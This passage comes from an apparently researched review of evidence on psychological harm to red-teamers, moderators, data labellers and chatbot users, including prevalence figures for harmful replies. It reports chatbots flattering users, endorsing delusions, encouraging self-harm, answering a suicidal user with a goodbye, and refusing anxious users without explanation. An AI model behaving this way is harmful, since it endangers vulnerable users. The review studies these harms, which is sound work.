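| Subscale: how others value the group | Fell | 2.20 | .040 | 0.492 |
| Subscale: one's worth as a member | Fell | 2.73 | .013 | 0.610 |
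| Subscale: one's own opinion of the group | No significant change | | .118 | |
| Subscale: the group's importance to one's identity | No significant change | | .086 | |

By convention, a *d* above 0.8 is large. But *d* calculated this way reflects how consistently people changed as well as how much, so a small rise in distress that nearly everyone shared would also produce a large *d*. The increases in distress and negative emotions are convincing for such a small group. The evidence that collective self-esteem fell is weaker, because the researchers ran ten tests and none of these falls would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. We also can't conclude that personal self-esteem was unaffected, because a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate drop.

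The cause of the distress is less clear because there was no control group. Participants rated their effort at 8.40 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating had larger increases in negative emotions (*r* = .536). Forty-five minutes of difficult work on a neutral subject might also have put some of them in a bad mood.

Participants also had to recall times when people had looked down on them so that they could use those memories to write prompts. One person tried several times to get the chatbot to produce a stereotype and never succeeded, but still felt ashamed of trying to make it agree that they were inferior. A content filter that blocked every harmful reply would not have prevented this shame. The scores therefore measure the effect of the whole task, not only of reading the chatbot's replies.

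### Distress and a sense of agency

In the interviews, participants described both hurt and pride. One said the replies made them sad about their own situation, but they were proud of having succeeded. Others felt relieved when the chatbot refused to insult their group. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because of their reactions, which included a pounding heart, shame, exhaustion and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

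Some participants found an insult worse coming from a chatbot than from a person, because they took the chatbot's replies to be what society really thinks. One said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Another felt helpless because the chatbot presented their group's disadvantages as unchangeable facts. Kim and colleagues think that people who know little about how chatbots work are more vulnerable to this, and recommend teaching participants how they work beforehand. They did not test whether that would help, and their own introductory lesson on AI bias evidently didn't prevent these reactions.

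Many participants also gained a sense of agency. They found that their experience of discrimination helped them notice subtle bias and ask better follow-up questions. Several said they would now trust AI less readily, and some wanted to protect others, particularly children, from believing everything it tells them. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. One called the process hurtful but hoped it would make AI a little more ethical. Kim and colleagues suggest that turning painful experiences into something useful may have protected participants' self-esteem.

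The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the evidence for distress. No questionnaire measured agency, and positive emotions did not rise. The introductory lesson had also presented red-teaming as a way to make AI safer, so participants may have repeated what they had just learned. Still, someone could plausibly be upset by a task and glad to have done it. To capture both reactions, a study would need to measure distress and also ask participants whether they would take part again and why.

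### Contributors to datasets on mental distress

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations for *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) to test how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Red-teamers also held 20 conversations of roughly 40 exchanges each with a chatbot. It responded harmfully in 18 of them, most often by flattering the user or going along with what they said. Such replies can sound warm and would probably get low toxicity scores, but they may be disturbing to read when the user is suicidal.

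Contributors knew the subject matter before they agreed to take part. They could decline or return tasks without penalty and had access to support. Only people who had specifically volunteered for adversarial work took part in the long conversations, which Rein and colleagues describe as the most intensive part of the project. Their ethics statement describes these protections but not how contributors felt, so we can't tell from it whether the protections were enough. Clinicians and counsellors may also cope better with this material than crowdworkers, because they are trained and have chosen to work with people in crisis.

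In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) recruited 321 people to judge whether Reddit users were in distress, based on their posts. People wrote the posts, and the study concerns AI only because the researchers compared participants' judgements with those of language models. Each participant labelled 30 posts for $10 an hour. The researchers selected four-fifths of the posts because software had marked them as showing at least mild distress, so the material was much more distressing than a random sample from the same forums.

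At the end, participants answered a short survey with open-ended questions about their insights and perceptions of the study. Someone upset by a post might have mentioned it there, but people who said nothing may have been fine or may have just wanted to finish, so the answers can't show how many were affected. Aquilina and colleagues could have added the single question from the Sparrow survey with almost no extra effort.

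### People who left and effects that came later

Surveys of participants miss many of the people who were hurt enough to quit. Welbl and colleagues say that some annotators opted out, but not how many or why. In their survey, 30% of respondents answered "much more", which would be 16 people if there were 53 respondents. If ten others had left because the texts upset them, and would have given the same answer, including them would raise the share to 41%. The Sparrow survey came after each task, so it could also miss people who saw the topic and went no further. One annotator told Glaese and colleagues that just being offered a task could distress someone, even if they skipped it.

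All 20 participants in the Korean study completed the questionnaires, and only one stopped the task early, by ten minutes. The researchers excluded seven other people for their own safety. That was the right decision, but it means the study can't show how the task affects people who already have symptoms of trauma.

The largest gap in this evidence is on lasting effects. The surveys took place during the work or soon after, so they could not detect unwanted memories or poor sleep that began weeks later. In the Korean study, participants answered the second set of questionnaires before the meditation break, and some of the distress may have faded within the hour. Kim and colleagues offered contacts for free counselling for a week, and nobody reported lasting distress. That is reassuring, but someone who feels ashamed may not ask for help. The researchers used the Impact of Event Scale-Revised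 only to screen applicants. Giving it to the 20 participants again a month later could have shown whether any had developed symptoms.

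## Surveys, interviews and case reports from people exposed at work

Studies of people who handle harmful content for a living can show the effects of months or years of exposure, which surveys taken straight after a task cannot. Most of this research concerns content moderators, who decide whether users' posts, pictures and videos break a platform's rules. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies that had tried to measure or improve moderators' well-being, and little agreement about what to measure. Even less research covers people whose job is to label or test AI output.

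### How distressed moderators are

Ruth Spence and Jeffrey DeMarco of Middlesex University carried out the strongest survey, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, which they published in 2025. A company that moderates content for the entertainment industry passed their anonymous questionnaire to its roughly 200 moderators, and 160 answered. With a response rate of 80%, the results are unlikely to come mainly from people with a grievance. Most respondents were men, most worked in Asia, and they had spent 21 months in the job on average. They completed three scales:

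- The CORE-10 measures psychological distress over the past week. Its ten questions cover anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself, and each scores from 0 to 4. A total of 10 or less is in the non-clinical range, 13 or more is associated with depression, and 25 or more is severe.
- The Short Warwick–Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale has seven questions about thoughts and feelings over the past two weeks. Totals run from 7 to 35, and 19.5 or less counts as low well-being.
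- The Secondary and Vicarious Trauma Scale has 17 statements, such as "I often feel sad", which people rate from 1 to 5. Spence's group wrote it for an earlier study and set no score that would suggest an illness. It can compare groups of moderators but can't show how many of them have a disorder.

The earlier study, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, was an anonymous online survey. The researchers advertised it through professional networks and social media and asked moderators to pass it on to colleagues (snowball sampling). Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, and those who felt harmed by the job may have been more likely to reply.

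| Result | Anonymous online survey | Company survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the CORE-10 | 188 | 160 |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score associated with depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Distress in the healthy range | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Low well-being | 27.4% | 28.8% |
| Average time in the job | 52 months | 21 months |

The difference in distress may come from who chose to reply, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and location. The company survey gives a better estimate for its own workforce, though a single firm can't represent the whole industry. Both surveys suggest that moderators are more distressed than most people. The average CORE-10 score at the company was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a study of 535 adults from the general population. The gap is smaller when moderators are compared with students, 17.2% of whom had moderate to severe distress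 in another study.

The anonymous survey found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of moderators, not the 93.1% that Pendse and colleagues cite. The survey placed 6.9% of respondents in the healthy range, and the 93.1% figure counts everyone else, including people with low or mild scores. About 40% of the sample fell outside the healthy range but scored below the cutoff that separates clinical from non-clinical groups.

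### Does more exposure mean more distress?

At the company, 29% of moderators saw content they found distressing every day. They scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. On the trauma scale, they scored 8.7 and 8.9 points higher. Spence and DeMarco adjusted these comparisons for age, sex, location and time in the job.

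They call this a dose–response effect, which usually means that harm rises with each increase in exposure. But moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often, so only daily exposure stood out. The groups were small, and the true difference in scores between moderators exposed daily and those exposed weekly or monthly could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 8.4 points, so the survey could have missed a more gradual rise. Of the 46 people who reported daily exposure, 16 had healthy or low distress scores, compared with 75 of the other 114.

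A survey that measures exposure and distress at the same time (a cross-sectional survey) can't show which caused the other. The problem is worse here because moderators reported how often they saw content they themselves found distressing. Someone who is already depressed may find more of the same material upsetting, so distress could raise reported exposure. The anonymous survey reduced this problem by asking about things "the average person might find upsetting", and it also found more distress among people exposed daily.

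Both surveys also miss people who have quit, who may be the worst affected. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, quote a moderator who thought more people left the teams with the worst content.

In the anonymous survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. They conclude that support and feedback soften the effect of exposure, which may be right, but they didn't test whether the same exposure did less harm to people with more support. They also acknowledge that guilt about breaks could be a symptom of distress.

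### What clinical interviews add

Questionnaires can greatly overstate how many people have a disorder. *I've Seen Enough*, a study by psychologists at the University of Washington, used questionnaires and clinical interviews with 19 moderators in the Seattle area. Five scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The study also surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and 26% scored above the cut-off. This group was not interviewed, so it is not known how many of them had PTSD.

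The Seattle study also had a comparison group of 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see distressing content. Interviewers found a current mood disorder in three moderators and nobody in the comparison group. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly in mood disorders or depression. Eleven moderators had a past diagnosis of major depression, compared with seven people in the comparison group, though some of those episodes may have begun before the job. The comparison group reported more problems with alcohol.

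The number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content did not predict their symptoms in either sample. The researchers point out that most moderators spent about four hours or less, so there was little variation to study. Negative thoughts, such as "I feel like I am up against the world", predicted symptoms much better, including symptoms three months later. This finding has limited value because such thoughts are often part of depression, and people who were already unwell at the start may have stayed unwell.

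### Whether well-being services help

The evidence on employer support is mixed. About two-thirds of the moderators in the company survey had used the company's well-being service. They had lower secondary trauma scores than those who hadn't (*p* = .036), but the two groups did not differ significantly in distress or general well-being. The researchers tested three outcomes, so one result this close to the usual threshold of .05 could be due to chance. Their earlier surveys had found no such benefit.

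Moderators' opinions of the service were more positive. Sixty-one percent said it made them feel heard or valued, and 40% said it improved their mental health. Both the scores and the opinions could be misleading. People who feel worse are more likely to seek help, which would make a useful service look ineffective, and people may praise a kind counsellor who hasn't reduced their symptoms. Following the same people over time, as researchers did in an 18-month resilience programme, is a better way to test whether a service helps.

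Almost a third of moderators had at least some concern about confidentiality, and those moderators were more distressed than the rest. Fear that a manager might hear about a counselling session could cause distress or stop people from speaking openly, but distressed people may also be more likely to distrust their employer.

Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said their well-being had improved, which suggests that harmful content isn't always the worst part of a job. Spence and DeMarco suggest this may be because the company had tailored its well-being service to moderators. Another possibility is that angry customers are harder to bear than offensive posts, which a moderator can at least remove.

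### Interviews with moderators, labellers and red-teamers

Interviews show what distress is like in daily life, but not how common it is. Spence and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators in eight countries who had viewed child sexual abuse material. They recruited them through social media, existing contacts and referrals. Ordinary situations that resembled the material brought back unwanted thoughts of it, and some moderators avoided children. Others became anxious or cynical about people in general.

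Some of the 11 interviewees said at first that the job didn't affect them, but all of them described difficulties when the interviewers asked further questions. A short well-being survey could easily miss effects like these. But repeated questions about harm may also lead people to blame the job for ordinary worries.

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied both moderators and people who work on the safety of AI systems. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22, including seven red-teamers, and later held workshops with 14. They recruited participants through technology companies, those companies' contractors and referrals. More than three-quarters of the survey respondents were full-time employees, so the results may not apply to crowdworkers.

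On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and they rarely had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts. Those who spent longer on content without a break slept worse (*r* = 0.43), as did those with more hours of exposure per week (*r* = 0.36). Both correlations are moderate, and the first means that time without a break could statistically account for about 18% of the differences in sleep quality. Long hours may disturb sleep whatever the content is, so these correlations aren't clear evidence that the content itself harms sleep.

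The survey included only nine red-teamers, too few to compare reliably with the others. They spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40. Guilt stood out in their interviews. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about it, and interpret this as moral injury. One red-teamer preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts because it allowed them to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". That fits the theory that inventing harmful prompts is a burden in itself, and suggests that prepared prompts could be a simple remedy, but one person's preference is weak evidence.

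Even in red-teaming, distress can come from sources other than AI output. One participant had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers use language, then share what they learned with the team. If this person slept badly, it would be hard to tell whether the chatbot or the blogs had caused it.

Several participants said they had expected an easy job and wanted better warnings about the content and its effects. All survey respondents had access to professional support such as therapy, but only 72% had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. One interviewee called therapy through work a waste because they couldn't discuss problems from outside the job. Another valued group sessions because colleagues were going through the same thing.

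### American data workers

Many people who train AI systems have far less support than the employees in *AURA*. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA is a union for people who work for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. This method probably attracted people with complaints, and both groups have an interest in publicising bad conditions.

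Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1% said it limited their time on sensitive content. Seventy percent said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for such content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. One worker said opting out might leave them with no tasks at all.

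AFP (2025) reports a very different account from Scale AI, a data-labelling company that was among the largest employers in the survey. The company said that it always warns workers about such topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. Both accounts could be true, each of different projects, since the respondents worked for 28 companies.

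Payment terms can also make the right to stop much less useful. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training tasks, described a task that gave workers two hours to make a model misbehave and paid them nothing if they failed. After 90 upsetting minutes, a worker would have a strong reason to continue and to try something worse.

The survey did not measure symptoms, so it can't show how many workers the content harmed. Some described severe distress, but often about human-made material, such as videos of people dying. Money was another likely cause of distress. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 86% worried about paying their bills. GIZ (2026), a report on data workers from Germany's development agency, also describes software that tracks keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time. This kind of surveillance could be stressful even for workers who label only harmless text.

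### A clinical case and the Kenyan labellers

The most detailed medical account, *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), describes a 35-year-old woman who came to a psychiatric clinic in Barcelona after five years as a moderator. She had no relevant psychiatric history. The material she had viewed included images of sexual assault and child abuse. For a year she had suffered daily panic attacks, intrusive images, insomnia and vivid nightmares. She was terrified for her son's safety, yet avoided him. Doctors diagnosed PTSD and treated her with psychological therapy and an antidepressant, but most symptoms persisted.

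A single case can't establish how often this happens or rule out other causes. But her symptoms do point to the job, because her fears for her son matched what she had been viewing. The case also shows how severe the illness can be.

The best-known case in AI involves text. In January 2023, *Time* reported that the outsourcing company Sama had employed workers in Kenya to label passages for OpenAI, including descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and suicide. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool for detecting such text and keeping it from ChatGPT's users. The workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. Four told the magazine that the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage. They said that counselling was rare and unhelpful, which Sama disputed.

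This testimony comes from a few people who spoke to a journalist, not from a survey or a court's finding. It is still important evidence because it suggests that text alone can leave someone with intrusive images. However, much of the text seems to have come from the internet, so people, rather than AI, probably wrote it.

Kenyan workers have also helped to study their own industry. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) has five members of the African Content Moderators Union among its co-authors. FES, a German political foundation, describes another project in which data workers acted as researchers. Some workers in Nairobi said they took dangerous drugs to cope with reviewing graphic violence every day. Workers may tell colleagues things they would not tell an employer, but neither project was designed to measure how common such problems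 are.

### Lawsuits, settlements and rulings

Moderators have taken companies to court in several countries, but few of the cases have produced a finding about harm. Spence and DeMarco mention an exception, in which a Spanish court ruled that a moderator's mental health condition was due to work. They also mention a case in which moderators accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of failing to protect them from psychological injury, which Meta settled. Companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators with PTSD, but they may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so a payment doesn't prove that the work caused the illness.

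Other claims remain allegations. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Samasource (now Sama) for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. One accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who didn't comply. The dispute over moderators in Nairobi was still active in November 2026, when *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) described workers who said the job had damaged their mental health.

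All of these cases concern what people post on social media. A ruling for the moderators could still affect AI companies, because they use similar contractors and sometimes the same ones. But a court decides whether an employer failed to give a particular worker the protection it owed them, so its ruling would be weak evidence of how dangerous a chatbot's replies are.

### From moderators to readers of AI text

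Findings about long shifts, poor pay and fear of losing work apply to AI work better than rates of illness do. The rates come from people who see a mixture of material, and none of the surveys separates the effects of text and images. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 77% of moderators saw hate speech, which may resemble what a chatbot could produce, but 34% saw child sexual abuse material.

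AI text is probably less harmful than images of real abuse, partly because readers know that the victims may not exist. One moderator in the 2023 interviews coped by treating the material "like a TV series" to avoid thinking about the actual people in it, which someone reading an invented story doesn't need to do. But text can still evoke vivid mental images. Among the international moderators in *I've Seen Enough* who reported a traumatic exposure, those who tended to think in images had more severe PTSD symptoms. Such people might find a written description nearly as hard to forget as a photograph.

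The surveys are an even worse guide to what happens to a participant exposed for one hour. The international moderators in *I've Seen Enough* averaged three hours of distressing content a day, so they saw more in a day than such a participant would see in a whole study. At Spence and DeMarco's company, people who saw distressing content weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those who saw it less often. A single hour of AI text is therefore unlikely to cause lasting illness in most people, though nobody has measured this directly. Telling participants that they have a one in four chance of moderate to severe distress, which is the rate among moderators, would be misleading.

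The DSM-5 criterion that moderators have relied on in court would rarely cover such a participant, because it requires repeated or extreme exposure and counts exposure through a screen only if it is work-related. A crowdworker who labels similar material every week might qualify.

Spence and colleagues found that moderators often learned to detach themselves from the material during their first few months, after an initial shock. A new study participant could be more vulnerable than a moderator in this respect, because someone who joins a study for an hour has no time to learn detachment and may go home without a colleague to talk to.

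## How often deployed chatbots produce harmful content, and what users report

A participant who spends an hour with a mainstream assistant will probably see no harmful output. OpenAI forecasts that fewer than one in a thousand replies from a recent model will break its rules on sexual content, and even fewer will break its rules on harassment or mental health. Other records of real use show much higher rates, up to about a third of conversations. The records differ in who shared their chats, what researchers counted as harmful, and whether they counted messages or conversations.

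### Rates from general-purpose assistants

The forecast comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the company took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply in each with one from the new model, and automatically graded the new replies against its content policies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that forecasts for earlier models closely tracked the rates measured in real use (*r* = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But the same graders produced both the forecasts and the measured rates, so the agreement can't reveal mistakes that the graders make consistently. The study also left out ChatGPT's temporary chats, which people may prefer for painful or embarrassing subjects.

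Outside researchers rely on conversations that users have agreed to release or have made public. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from public links to chats with five assistants, and checked the text with OpenAI's moderation service and Detoxify, a freely available toxicity classifier. WildChat, an older collection, contains chats from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for agreeing to release their conversations. A later, larger version kept 3.20 million conversations after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied users' messages in 777,453 English conversations from 2023, many of them from Chatbot Arena,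 a site where people compare models.

| Conversations | What counted as harmful | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol, forecast by OpenAI | Sexual content that breaks policy | Reply | 0.07% |
| Same | Mental health reply that breaks policy | Reply | 0.02% |
| Same | Harassment that breaks policy | Reply | 0.0086% |
| Public links, Yan and colleagues | Flag from Detoxify / from OpenAI's service | Reply | 1.6% / 3.2% |
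| Same | At least one flagged reply | Conversation | 3.0% / 5.8% |
| WildChat, original version | Flag from OpenAI's service | Reply | 5.18% |
| WildChat, larger version | Removed as toxic | Conversation | About 32% |
| Chatbot Arena and a related site, Zeng and colleagues | Flag from OpenAI's service | User's message | 3.65% |

None of these figures counts users, so they can't show how many people have ever received a harmful reply.

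Part of the gap comes from the definition of harm. A classifier may flag a violent scene in a story or a frank answer about suicide, even though OpenAI's policies may permit both. The rates also depend on the classifier. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of replies from Claude, the highest rate of the five assistants, while OpenAI's service flagged 3.1%, about the average. Yan and colleagues had only 946 conversations with Claude, so a few long ones could have strongly affected its rates. Perplexity, which people use mainly for searching, had the lowest rate with both classifiers.

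Users also ask for much of the harmful content. Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's service flagged 4.03% of users' first messages, before the chatbot had replied, and 3.25% of later ones. The share of conversations with harassing or hateful language from the user varied thirteenfold between models, mostly because users' first messages differed, so some models apparently attracted people who wanted toxic content. Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their figures as typical of ordinary use. In the public links, too, users who wrote more toxic messages got more toxic replies, whichever assistant they used.

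But differences in what people ask probably don't explain most of the gap between WildChat and OpenAI's forecast. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 old WildChat prompts. The resulting rates of various failures differed from those in current ChatGPT use by a factor of three to four on average, whereas the gap in the table is far larger. Newer models and a narrower definition of harm are likely to account for more of the gap. Before recruiting anyone, researchers could estimate failure rates the same way, by running public prompts through the model they plan to study. The estimates would be rough, since 95% of those in the paper fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate.

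Suppose that 200 participants each receive 20 replies, for a total of 4,000. At OpenAI's forecast rates, about three replies would break the rules on sexual content, one would break the rules on mental health, and probably none would count as harassment. At the rates for public links, a classifier would flag 64 or 128 replies, depending on the classifier. A study about planning holidays should produce fewer than even the lower figures suggest, because those figures include replies to people who asked for sexual content. A study about depression might produce more of the mental health failures. Newer models are not always safer. OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than the model before it, though fewer bad replies about mental health.

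Safety test scores can't replace these rates. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 5% of difficult test prompts on sexual content, roughly 70 times the rate forecast for real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning that such error rates don't represent average traffic. None of the rates in the table covers image or video generators, because OpenAI left conversations involving images out of its forecast and the other researchers scored only text.

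### Companion chatbots

People who use companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, may encounter much more harmful content. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 30,000 conversations that users posted as screenshots between January 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit forums about products such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. An AI model transcribed the screenshots with about 90% accuracy. Most conversations were short excerpts, with a median of five turns.

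Chu and colleagues scored every turn with OpenAI's moderation service for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. In 26.78% of the conversations, the user or the chatbot wrote something that scored above 0.5, which the researchers call "extremely harmful". That label is misleading, because the scores measure how confident the service is that the text is harmful, not how severe the harm is.

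Harmful content in the chatbots' replies was only weakly related to harmful content in the users' messages. Replies scored about 0.21 higher for sexual content after a user message that scored 1 than after one that scored 0. For harassment, the difference was about 0.12. Over a whole conversation, users and chatbots had similar average scores for sexual content and harassment, but chatbots scored slightly lower for violence and self-harm.

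Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their own counts make this doubtful. In the first turn shown, users' text passed the 0.5 threshold for harassment 827 times and chatbots' text 679 times. Over the first four turns, chatbots' text passed the threshold for the first time in a conversation more often than users' text did, both for harassment (2,339 times against 1,947) and for violence (1,909 against 1,476). Chatbots wrote about 20% more turns than users, which may explain most of that difference. A screenshot can also begin in the middle of a conversation and leave out whatever provoked the first message it shows.

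Chatbots played along with about 60–70% of users' high-scoring sexual and violent messages and about 45% of the harassing ones. They rarely refused. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, sorted the replies into types such as refusing, retaliating and playing along. It agreed with human annotators on only 61.3% of a sample of 100 replies, so the percentages are imprecise. They are also shares of replies to high-scoring messages, not of all replies or conversations. Playing along may be what the user wants, as when someone writes a horror story with the chatbot.

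Chatbots handled messages about self-harm differently, politely refusing about 12% of the time and giving an incoherent reply or no answer about 27% of the time. In one example, a user said they planned to end their life that night, and the chatbot replied with a one-word goodbye. A toxicity classifier would not flag that reply, even though it is a terrible response to a suicidal user.

Companion chatbots may produce far less harmful content than these conversations suggest, because people post the exchanges they find shocking or funny. If 1% of all conversations contained harmful content, and users were 36 times as likely to post those conversations as others, about 27% of posted conversations would contain it. Redditors often rewarded such posts with jokes and mock praise, which gives people a reason to provoke a chatbot and share the result. But users who were frightened or humiliated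 by a chatbot might not post the conversation. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample overrepresents extreme exchanges, and recommend studying full chat histories volunteered by users.

### What users say happened to them

Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote but not how the user felt, so other researchers have asked users directly. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed 283 people, nearly all recruited through UserTesting, a platform that pays people for feedback on products. UserTesting recruits had to be American adults with personal experience of mental health problems who said that a chatbot had affected them badly, so the survey can't show how common such experiences are. Most participants received about $10, which also gave people a small financial reason to report a bad experience.

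The researchers analysed 290 experiences, 70% of them with ChatGPT. In just over half, people said the effects had interfered with their daily activities. In 83%, people noticed the effects immediately. They lasted a few days in 34% of cases, a few weeks in 28%, and months or longer in about a quarter. People reported these durations from memory, and those with existing mental health problems may find it hard to tell which later symptoms the chatbot caused.

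Chandra and colleagues sorted the answers into 19 kinds of chatbot behaviour and 21 kinds of effect. Some of the behaviours fit the usual idea of harmful output, such as demeaning stereotypes, unwanted sexual content, or potentially harmful diet plans given to someone with an eating disorder. Many of the others would pass a content filter. For example, a person who asked about the symptoms of genetic diseases got distressing stories about patients. Another asked for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when the chatbot refused without a proper explanation. The effects included distress, worse anxiety or depression, reminders of past trauma, and feeling they had nobody to turn to.

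The researchers then discussed the results in three workshops with seven people from an advisory board on technology and mental health. The participants wanted chatbots to respond with empathy, to ask questions before suggesting solutions, and to explain what they can't do. They also recommended that a chatbot withdraw safely from some conversations, especially those about medical advice. That could be hard to do well, because refusals had hurt some of the survey respondents.

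*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) describes more severe cases. The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by AI, collected the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Raters with clinical experience analysed 185 of the accounts, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends or others who knew them.

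| What the account described | People affected (95) | People who knew them (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional beliefs | 46 | 56 |
| Chatbot endorsed the person's beliefs | 36 | 23 |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 20 | 1 |
| Isolation | 29 | 76 |
| Admission to hospital | 19 | 20 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 7 | 4 |
| Death by suicide | Not applicable | 4 |

The two groups noticed different things. Relatives could see someone withdraw from the family but may never have read the chats, and their form didn't ask what the chatbot wrote. Nobody verified the accounts or the diagnoses. The raters, who worked from short descriptions, agreed only moderately about whether a person had delusions (Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Morrin and colleagues describe the results as an early warning and say the results can't show how common such harm is or whether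 chatbots caused it.

### Flattery, delusion and dependence

Most of these accounts don't describe toxic content. The raters recorded a chatbot encouraging harm in 21 of the 185 accounts and endorsing the person's beliefs in 59. A reply that congratulates someone on an imaginary scientific breakthrough might please them. Among the 102 accounts with clear delusions, the most common theme, found in 47, was a belief that the AI was conscious.

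Dependence concerns how someone uses a chatbot over time, not what any single reply contains. The raters found signs of compulsive use in 24 accounts. Among accounts that gave the length of use, the median was 12 months. Some people surveyed by Chandra and colleagues also described becoming attached to a chatbot or preferring it to human company. A participant who chats for an hour is unlikely to become dependent, but researchers who ask people to talk to a companion chatbot every day for weeks should take that risk seriously.

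Flattery may contribute to both problems, but the evidence is weak. Many people said the harm began in the middle of 2025, after OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. However, the form opened in August, so people may have been reporting their most recent experiences.

### What a single incident can establish

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa from its website after users reported that it had recommended counting calories and losing weight. That advice might be harmless for many people, but it is dangerous for people with eating disorders, whom Tessa was meant to help. The charity's checks had not prevented the advice, but the incident did not show how many people received it or whether anyone became more ill.

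Lawsuits can reveal much longer chat records. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since months of conversation can include both good replies and terrible ones. The chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but it is much harder to determine whether he would have lived without it. Even a ruling for his parents would not establish how often such deaths occur.

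### Why there is no rate of psychological injury

To calculate a rate of injury, researchers would need to know how many people were exposed to harmful output and how many were injured by it. Chat logs record exposure but not users' health. Users' accounts describe injuries, but they leave out people who used the same chatbots without harm and those who suffered and told no one. Dividing the 185 accounts by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would give a tiny, meaningless number, because most of those users have never heard of the support group's form.

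Even a complete count of people who became ill while using a chatbot would not show whether chatbots caused the illness. With so many users, some will develop psychosis or become suicidal for unrelated reasons, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. To find out, researchers would have to assess a large group of people before they began using a chatbot heavily, follow them for months with access to their chats, and compare them with similar people who used it little or not at all.

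## What participants are told: consent rules and disclosure in practice

Researchers can tell participants what kinds of content a chatbot may produce, how people sometimes react and what happens if someone wants to stop, although nobody can tell them their exact chance of being hurt by its replies. American rules require these disclosures for much university research, but they don't cover a lot of the work in which people read harmful output.

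### What the Common Rule requires

The Common Rule, the main set of US regulations on research with people, applies to research that federal agencies carry out or support (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). Nearly all American universities follow it regardless of who funds the research, according to McKee's *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023).

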